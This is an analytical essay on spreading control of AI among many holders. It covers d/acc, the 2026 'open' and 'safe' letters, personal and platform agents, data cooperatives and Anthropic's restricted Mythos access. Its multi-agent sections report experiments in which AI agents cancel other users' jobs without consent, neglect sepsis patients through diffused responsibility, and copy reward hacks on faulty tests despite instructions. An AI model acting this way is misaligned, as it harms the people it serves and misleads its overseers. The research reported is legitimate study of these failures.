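Vitalik Buterin's d/acc aims to make wide distribution safe without giving anyone central control. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means developing protective technology faster than technology that helps attackers. *d/acc* (2025) argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, and that when attacking is easy, people either live with constant danger or accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them.

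He therefore accepts part of Bostrom's case. Spreading AI without improving defences could prevent a dictatorship but leave everyone exposed to catastrophe. He objects to central control because the centre can be the source of the danger. He points out that governments funded the research that may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and he expects any safety law to exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

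Under the many-holders calculation, defences would have to stop roughly 99% of attempts that would otherwise cause a catastrophe to keep the yearly risk from a thousand holders at 1%. For ten thousand holders, they would have to stop roughly 99.9%. Defences can also limit the damage from a successful attack so that it is no longer a catastrophe.

Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. Wastewater monitoring finds outbreaks early, filters clean the air in most buildings, and people carry devices that detect the virus in a room or on their breath. Hospitals anywhere can use open instructions to make a vaccine within weeks. The outbreak dies out because 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home when their device warns them.

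An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose the average is three without precautions, and filters halve it to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that completely stop them from infecting others, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak fades. If the precautions are only half effective, the average is 1.05 and the outbreak still grows slowly. Stopping a more contagious virus would take better filters or more cooperation. But filters and detectors have the great advantage that they can be in place before anyone knows what the virus is.

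Biology is also where attackers seem most likely to keep the advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and deliver even in the best case. An attacker can choose a pathogen that existing defences handle badly, and installing filters in every building takes much longer than downloading a model. Until those defences exist, restricting DNA synthesis and the most dangerous biological capabilities seems safer than relying on d/acc alone.

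Computer security is more favourable to defenders. They can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and can send a repair to millions of machines almost immediately. A mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly can rule out some flaws. Open-weight models also trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders time if they can use the better models first. But an attacker needs only one way in. Defenders still have to install the repairs, and a hospital may be unable to switch off old equipment to update it.

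Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment partly liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give companies a reason to secure their systems without requiring anyone to approve every AI model. The rule might be harsh on a small clinic that can't afford good security, and it couldn't be enforced if the catastrophe were large enough to leave nobody to sue.

The objection Buterin found most convincing is that defences may take too long. If AGI were three years away and superintelligence another three, there would be little time to rebuild the world's ventilation and software. If liability proved insufficient, he proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, though not those in consumer laptops, would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would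 work for every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one country or company.

This is a large concession to central control, even with that control divided between three bodies. Since all three would have to sign, any one of them could halt most of the world's AI. That would make it hard to keep a dangerous system running, but it would also give each body a powerful threat. The proposal is most attractive if the bodies would use this power only in an emergency, which somebody would have to ensure.

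### The "open" and "safe" letters of 2026

In July 2026, the AI industry published two letters that people soon called "open" and "safe". The first followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached the best American models in performance, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

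The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated July 24 and had 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. By August 3 more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* page (2026) includes Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX.

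The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Many of them had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more organisations run their own models.

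Anthropic did not sign, and it has an interest too, since it sells access to closed models. Amodei agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, and said the company had never advocated banning them. He disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation. Testing seems the better approach when it is unknown whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, but it would have to be done before release, and Amodei accepts that it would be effective only if China took part.

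The "safe" letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28. Employees of frontier AI companies, signing as individuals, warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures on August 2.

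Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives early figures showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. Mowshowitz supports the letter and thinks its cautious wording helped attract so many senior people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity if companies rush ahead, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger.

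The two requests are compatible enough that OpenAI signed the first letter and endorsed the second. A government could encourage schools and businesses to run today's open models while preparing to slow the automation of AI research. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects that this would produce a two-tier arrangement in which AI spreads throughout society, but the few companies at the frontier could become indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules. That is a serious risk if governments and independent researchers can't assess frontier models for themselves.

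The requests would conflict if an open-weight model became able to automate AI research. A government could order a few companies to stop, but it couldn't give the same order to everyone who had downloaded the weights. It would have to control the chips, and the countries that make and own them would then decide how much AI everyone else could use.

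## AI held by individuals

Individuals have very different amounts of control over AI depending on how they get it. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a person has downloaded and runs at home. Most people instead rent AI from a company. In 2026, Meta and OpenAI launched personal agents, AI systems that act for one person across services, for example by writing, buying or negotiating. A supplier could also bind a personal agent, by law or by technology, to serve only its user.

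### Renting, binding and owning an agent

| | Subscription to a company's agent | Agent bound to its user | Model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data? | The company, and any service the agent contacts | Only the user if encryption protects it; otherwise the supplier too | Only the user, until the agent contacts a service |
| Who can change its behaviour? | The company; the user can adjust settings | The user, and the supplier within its duty to the user | The user, within the licence |
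| Who can end the service? | The company | The supplier, within the law and the contract | Only the user |

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as agents within ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), so it runs on machines the user does not control. In November OpenAI began sending some of the Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than its best one. The decision was OpenAI's, though subscribers may well have benefited, since greater efficiency helped the company offer Dots on a cheaper plan.

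Subscribers have partial control over what OpenAI's systems remember about them. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a system called Dreaming, which combines information from past conversations and updates it automatically. OpenAI admits that users can't see the whole profile. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), they can delete or correct outdated memories and use temporary chats that don't change the memory.

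A legal duty like the one lawyers owe their clients would forbid a supplier to use an AI agent against its user's interests. The supplier could still read the user's data, though, and the user would have to discover a breach before suing. Encryption could stop the supplier from reading the data. Neither the duty nor encryption would keep the service running if the supplier went bankrupt.

A model on the user's own machine avoids these problems only while it works without outside services. If it books a flight, the airline sees the booking, and the airline's website may block automated visitors. The user also has to do jobs that a supplier would otherwise do, such as installing security updates and noticing when a malicious email has tricked the agent.

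### What a home computer can run

The main limit on running a model at home is memory. The weights take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each therefore needs 15 GB, and one with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
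| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The computer also needs room for its other programs and for the text the model is working on. The 30-billion-parameter model is therefore too big for a laptop with 16 GB of memory but fits comfortably in one with 32 GB. The trillion-parameter model would fill more than six of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which have 80 GB each.

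Speed is the other limit. A computer running an ordinary model has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce each token. A laptop that reads 150 GB a second can therefore get at most 10 tokens a second from a 15 GB model. That is fast enough for a conversation, but an agent that needs a million tokens to finish a job would take more than a day. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them much faster, but the whole model still has to fit in memory.

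Within these limits, local models in 2026 could draft letters, summarise documents, answer questions about a person's own files and write short programs. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, needs only 16 GB of memory at 4 bits, so a good laptop could run a model that rivals Grok 4 on several benchmarks. But the three-month gap between open and closed models applies to systems such as Kimi K3, which need data-centre hardware, so someone relying on a laptop is more than three months behind. A person could rent a machine to run a larger open model. They would then depend on a supplier again, but could switch more easily because other companies could run the same weights.

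In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) expects more AI to move onto personal devices. Like Barak, Ahn compares today's AI to the mainframe era, but thinks this shift is already starting, as devices gain specialised chips and small models improve. Companies would still train the core models, and each person's device would adapt them using data that stays on the device. Ahn offers no measurements of what such devices can do. If the forecast is right, individuals would gain control over how their current model works but would still depend on companies to train the next one.

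### The case for giving everyone an agent

Company-run agents have spread quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Some have probably stopped using it. OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on December 2 extended it to its $20 plan and to much of Europe. These prices may not last. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year.

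The companies present wide access as a way to give people more power over their own lives. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's products, wants each user to have an agent that can help with everything in life, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief argues that AI makes it practical for people to pursue ideas they once lacked the time, money or expertise for.

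*Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an August 2026 interview in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more political argument. He worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also worried about AI escaping human control, but thought that people frightened by this risk might give up too much liberty for safety and so bring about the concentration he feared. He predicted a boom in small businesses, but admitted that AI's effects were arriving more slowly than he had expected.

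The economic part of this case has some support. In Cai and colleagues' Chinese study, small firms accounted for all the extra businesses in neighbourhoods with AI patents, and their founders did not need to own a frontier model. But Altman spoke of control, and a Dot gives its user only access. If thousands of subscribers used their agents to campaign for a law that OpenAI opposed, OpenAI could make the agents less helpful, raise the price or close the accounts. It might never do so, but the subscribers would depend on its choosing not to. Wheatley notes that OpenAI's most powerful models remain closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. At 4 bits these need about 10 GB and 60 GB of memory, so the smaller one would run on many laptops.

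Being able to switch to a competitor protects subscribers less if their agent has learned their habits over years and they can't easily take its memory with them.

### Agents that serve users rather than platforms

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish platform agents, which companies control and design for their own benefit, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. They expect platform agents to dominate by default, because companies such as Google and Meta already have billions of users and need to recoup their spending on AI.

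A platform agent and an agent advocate could book different hotel rooms for the same user. Suppose one suitable room costs $180 and another costs $200, and the hotel with the $200 room pays the platform a 15% commission. A platform agent that chose the $200 room would cost its user $20 and earn its owner $30. An agent advocate would choose the $180 room. The platform agent's user might never know about the cheaper room, because people who delegate their shopping stop comparing prices themselves.

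Kapoor and colleagues also worry about surveillance and persuasion. Today's advertisers rely mostly on statistical guesses, and few people click on any given advertisement. An agent that read someone's messages and managed their money could tailor its attempts to influence them. It could also control which news they saw and refuse tasks that broke the platform's rules, legitimate or not.

An agent advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine feeds from several social networks, or set up a group chat among people who use different messaging services. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) similarly proposes an agent that the user fully owns. Kapoor and colleagues recommend three measures to make agent advocates practical.

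- **Public computing power and open models.** A small company that builds its agent on a closed model is vulnerable if the model's owner changes strategy.
- **Open standards.** Agents would carry credentials that linked them to an accountable person or company, and would communicate through shared protocols. Clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.
- **Competition rules.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and might require platforms to give authorised agents a direct connection.

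Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge serious objections to agent advocates. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent stays loyal. The companies that build agent advocates could later turn them into platform agents, because they also need to make money. Many people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed. Agent advocates could also help criminals, as open-weight models can.

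Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents are better placed than earlier technologies to break a platform's hold on its users. A new social network is useless to a person until their friends join it, but an agent can work with the networks people already use. This argument is convincing only if platforms have to let the agents in, so much of the proposal depends on the competition rules. Kapoor and colleagues think the clearinghouses would not become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But a clearinghouse that every agent had to use could still decide whom to exclude, so the clearinghouses would need oversight too.

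### Cheap bargaining

If everyone had a loyal agent, people might be able to settle many conflicts without a central authority. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, builds on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. When bargaining is easy, a polluter and its neighbours can make a deal that leaves both better off. But bargaining is usually hard, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Governments therefore impose general rules, even though they lack the local knowledge that Hayek emphasised.

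One of Krier's examples is a delivery lorry that wants to use a residential street. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short cut saves the driver $3 and that 40 households would each accept 5 cents to put up with the fumes. The driver could pay them $2 and still gain $1. If arranging each payment cost 10 cents, the total of $4 would exceed that gain. If AI agents could do it for a tenth of a cent each, the deal would go ahead. A lorry that saved only $1.50 would take another route, and an ambulance could pass without paying.

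The example assumes that the residents have a right to clean air. If the driver had a right to use the street, the residents would have to pay the driver to stay away. They would offer up to $2 and the driver would want at least $3, so the lorry would still come, but the residents would receive nothing. Krier accepts that making bargaining easier can't determine who should start with which rights, and leaves that to courts and democratic politics. Wealth also affects the bargain, since a poor household that needs the money may accept fumes for 5 cents.

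Krier hopes agents will help poorer people by letting them bargain together. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's pollution. Governments could give vouchers to people who couldn't afford a good agent. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but AI may not follow that pattern. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* that OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan in September. Until December, only people paying at least $100 a month could use Dots.

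Holdouts are harder to deal with, because when a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each has a reason to demand too much. Krier suggests that the owners privately report the lowest price they would accept and all receive a common price, and argues that they would then do best to report honestly. This is true only if their reports don't affect the price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay each of them up to $50,000. The lowest common price that satisfies everyone is $30,000. If the third owner claims to need $45,000, the deal still goes through and all three receive $45,000. Krier also proposes taxing owners on the values they claim, which would discourage such exaggeration but might be hard on someone who asks a high price because they love their home.

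Making communication easier can also remove useful information. A reader commenting on the essay gives the example of job applications. A carefully written application used to show that the applicant wanted the job, but now that AI lets people send hundreds, employers find it harder to tell who is serious.

Krier expects agents to obey their users only within limits. The law would set the outer bounds and forbid catastrophic risks that no payment could put right, such as making a pathogen. The provider's terms would apply within the law, and the user's wishes within those terms. Krier relies on competition to keep providers honest and expects barriers to switching to nearly disappear, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect them to grow as agents learn more about their users. *The Coasean Singularity*, a study of markets with AI agents, concludes that the results depend on whether agents work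 within one platform or across several.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

Even loyal agents may fail to reach good deals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in four simulated settings where users had to share something scarce. It compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent, using up to five models and 77 scenarios. The table gives average results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, when the team's agents could message one another.

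| Setting | What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget of AI tokens | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines for testing code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84% | 71% |

The computing and software scores are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while rebooking anyone displaced. In the remaining setting, groups shared a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team.

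The teams failed in different ways. In the computing setting, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group could get a good result while harming users whose agents had not agreed to the changes.

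Some failures had simple fixes. In the group orders, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for it to read. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that agents had to read their messages before paying, Opus 5 honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in a rerun without the rule. In the clinic, clear instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions.

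The single agent had enough capacity to serve every user, and it had no owner who profited by favouring some users over others. A company that ran one agent for a whole city might coordinate its residents well and still steer them towards its advertisers' hotels. *Worse Together* measures how much people lose through poor coordination. They would have to weigh that loss against the risk of being steered.

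### When agents leave safety to one another

Agents can also behave worse in groups when they share a goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams could behave less ethically than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. In one task, either a single Claude agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers was asked to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

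The software could not meet both its treatment target and its cost target. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the lowest possible average was $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and teams generally put less weight on lives than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only 1 point.

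Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The evidence was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender, where the smallest gap was 3 points, for Mythos Preview. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down what safety required.

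These teams worked for one employer, so they are a better model of a company than of neighbours with personal agents. But neighbours' agents might have even less reason to take responsibility for a shared problem. If a thousand agents each book a car for the same evening, none of them is responsible for noticing that the traffic is blocking an ambulance.

### How cheating spreads

Bad behaviour can also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to tailor their programs to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

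Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a record showing that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw those cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

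In one experiment, early warnings reduced cheating. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one honest agent warned the group and 2 after two warnings. But once a cheat was recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Behavior also differed by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Personal agents could encounter similar records in online markets. If one seller's agent made a false claim about a used car and the site accepted it, other sellers' agents might copy the claim. Vaid's results make this plausible but don't show how often it would happen. All of the experiments concerned programming, and most used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted.

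### From simulations to society

The three sets of experiments are good evidence that testing an agent alone can't establish how it will behave among other agents, but much weaker evidence about how a society full of personal agents would turn out. Paliskara and colleagues built their scenarios around scarcity, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that nobody could meet, so neither study can show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary life. The effects also varied greatly in size between models, and developers could train future models to cooperate better.

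The simulations also left out much of what helps people cooperate. A person who cheats a neighbour may lose a friend or face a lawsuit, but the agents met briefly and had no reputation to protect. They also couldn't buy computing time or appointments from one another, so the experiments didn't test the priced bargaining Krier has in mind. In practice, humans might also step in if they saw an agent neglect an urgent patient.

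Real societies could have problems that don't appear in small experiments, especially if most personal agents run on the same few models. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents dividing their requests between shared services. With two of the models, groups did markedly worse when all nine agents received the same random number than when each received a different one. Millions of similar agents reading the same traffic report might likewise all choose the same shortcut. Ahn gives this risk as a reason to want varied personal AI, and warns that markets could become fragile if investment firms rely on one model.

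The remedies depended on someone with the authority to set rules. In the clinic experiment, the researchers wrote the booking instructions and already knew what the clinic wanted. Neighbours whose agents shared a street would first have to agree on what they wanted, and then on who could change the rules when the rules stopped working.

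## Systems shared by a group

People who share an AI system have to agree on rules and on who may change them. They may accept that work because together they have more data, money and expertise than any member has alone. A hospital that sees five patients a year with a rare disease can't train a useful model on their records, but 100 such hospitals would together have records from 500 patients a year. A group can also set terms that an outside supplier would be unlikely to offer, such as a ban on making money from its members' recordings.

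The case for such systems predates ChatGPT. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) objected that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had put $1 billion under the direction of about 150 people. They urged funders to support more cooperative approaches, citing Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as successes.

### Data cooperatives

*Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) describes data cooperatives as organisations that let people jointly control, manage and benefit from their data under democratic rules. Suppose 2,000 delivery drivers form one. Each driver chooses which records of journeys and pay to contribute, and the cooperative trains a model that estimates what a job will pay after fuel and waiting time. Members use the model free, a city planning new roads pays a fee to use it, and an insurer that wants to raise individual drivers'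 premiums can't use it. An elected board handles daily business, but only a vote of all the members can admit a new kind of user.

*From Theory to Action* (Nicole, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 experts and finds that data cooperatives remain rare and often small, although cooperatives of all kinds reach 12% of the world's population. Mendonça and colleagues identify coordination, scale and member engagement as difficulties. In a drivers' cooperative, for example, one driver's records are worth little, so few drivers will attend a meeting about them, and the model isn't much use until many drivers have joined.

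### Training a model without pooling the records

Privacy law often stops hospitals from handing patients' records to one another. Federated learning gets round this by sending the model to the data, as Lifebit's *Beyond Central Control* explains. It works in rounds:

1. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed parameters and keeps the records.
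4. The coordinator averages the parameters, and the next round starts from that average.

The usual method weights each hospital by its number of records, n. If training moves a parameter to w₁ at the first hospital, w₂ at the second and so on, then

new value = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Suppose three hospitals want to predict how long patients take to recover from an operation. Their model has one parameter, the extra days of recovery for each decade of a patient's age.

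| Hospital | Records | Value after local training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 |
| C | 600 | 0.4 |

The new value is (20 + 90 + 240) ÷ 1,000, or 0.35 days. A real system does the same for millions or billions of parameters, over many rounds.

The choice of weights affects who has influence, and this rule gives hospital C 60% of it. Counting the three hospitals equally would give a result of 0.30, which is closer to what the two smaller hospitals found but gives each of C's patients much less weight. If C treats mostly city patients and A mostly farmers, the shared model may fit A's patients badly.

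Keeping the records at each hospital doesn't guarantee privacy either. If hospitals A and B share their contributions with each other and know how many records C has, they can subtract those contributions from the average and work out C's value exactly. With larger models, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of the records from the parameters a hospital sends. Hospitals can add random noise to those parameters, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

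### Māori speech and Indonesian news

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes), according to RNZ (2024), the national public broadcaster. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) explains that speech recognition worked only for mainstream languages, and that indigenous communities struggled to get enough labelled recordings to train their own systems.

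Te Hiku collected labelled speech by asking people to read aloud. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. This produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech, about seven minutes for each person who signed up. The resulting system is 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% for speech that mixes it with English, *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports. Te Hiku uses it to transcribe its archive of native speakers.

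Contributors keep ownership of their recordings. Te Hiku's licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), prohibits uses such as discrimination and surveillance, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. When RNZ gave Te Hiku access to old broadcasts, its conditions barred anyone from profiting from that access or reusing the recordings beyond what the two had agreed. They also required a review of how well the tools handled dialects and old names.

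Te Hiku controls its data and models but not the rest of the AI stack. It built its first speech recogniser with DeepSpeech, which is free software, and later adopted an Nvidia toolkit. It also won outside research funding in 2019. In another Māori project, a university researcher named Keegan has built a text-to-speech model and is discussing guardianship of it with three iwi instead of releasing it publicly. This project is less secure than Te Hiku's because a Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power for only a year.

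The non-profit OpenMined is trying a different approach with 70 news organisations in Indonesia. AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* describes a system in which an AI queries the publishers' content when it needs an answer and receives the relevant information without a copy of the content. A publisher could leave such a system by refusing further queries. Leaving would be much harder if a developer had trained a model on its articles, because what the model had learned would remain in the weights. OpenMined is still building the system and has yet to show that publishers will earn enough to stay.

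### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

Elinor Ostrom's work on fisheries, forests and irrigation gives some idea of which shared systems will last. Many economists had expected all such systems to fail, because each fisher gains from an extra catch but everyone loses when the fish run out. Ostrom found that many did fail, but others had lasted for centuries, and these had several features in common.

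- **Defined users.** Everyone knew who could take fish or water, and how much.
- **Rules made by those who bear the consequences.** The people who used the resource also governed it.
- **Monitoring by users.** Farmers and fishers noticed cheating in the course of their own work, and several overlapping checks meant that one failure did not bring down the rest.
- **Nested organisation.** Small groups ran their own affairs within larger ones that handled what they could not.

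In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Chalmers illustrates nesting with the farms around Valencia, Spain. Associations of irrigators divide each canal's water and check that their members comply. A tribunal settles disputes between the associations, and it has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

Te Hiku fits this pattern fairly well. It belongs to five specific iwi, and its language specialists work with its engineers to find out why the system makes mistakes. Speakers are also likely to be the first to notice a badly transcribed name. The drivers' cooperative would have a defined group of users and elected rule-makers, but its members would have trouble monitoring an insurer that had obtained a copy of the model.

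### How a model differs from a fishery

Unlike fish in a shared fishery, which can run out, a model isn't used up when people copy it. A group therefore can't justify keeping outsiders away from a model by saying they would exhaust it.

Computing time is like fish in a shared fishery, in that one member's use leaves less for the others. A cooperative that rents 1,000 hours of chip time a month can give 50 members 20 hours each, but only 10 each if it admits another 50. It needs rules about who may use the chips and for how long, even if it gives the model away.

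People's willingness to contribute can also run out. If a company took Te Hiku's model and sold Māori lessons back to the people who had recorded the phrases, fewer of them might volunteer next time. A boundary on who may use the model can protect that goodwill, even though copying doesn't damage the model. But this boundary is harder to police than a fishing ground's, because Te Hiku can't see what someone does with a model on a private computer the way fishers can see a strange boat. A group can monitor use more easily if it keeps the model on its own machines and lets others use it remotely, but then everyone else depends on the group.

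A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay raised another difference. Ostrom's fishers wanted both to use the resource and to preserve it, while taxi drivers asked to judge the safety of driverless cars may simply want to keep them off the road. People who bear the consequences of a technology know things that others don't, but they may write rules that protect their own position at everyone else's expense.

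### When a boundary becomes a club

A shared system is closed if the group that holds it bars outsiders, or bars its own members from inspecting or leaving it. Suppose ten of a city's twelve hospitals train a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Excluding the other two for refusing to protect patients' records would be reasonable if they could join as soon as they complied. If the ten excluded them to take their patients, the group would be a cartel, even though its software and members would be the same.

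The most important example of restricted access in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, which gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive use. The model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

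| Date in 2026 | Who gained access or could apply | Ground for admission |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 others | They build or maintain critical software |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries | A successful attack on their code could be catastrophic |
| October 6 | Any security team, and individuals for the lowest of three tiers | Identity checks and security controls, which are stricter in the higher tiers |

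Access was limited to hand-picked members for six months. The first members received up to $100 million in credits to run the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), most of the organisations added in June were ones where an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The project had roughly 200 members, at most about 0.1% of that number.

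In October, under *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic began taking applications instead of selecting participants itself. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, while simulated attacks require a higher tier that only organisations can join.

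Restricted access now matters less for ordinary work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the latest restricted model has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use with safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. People without special access mainly lose help with cybersecurity and some kinds of biology.

### What the excluded said

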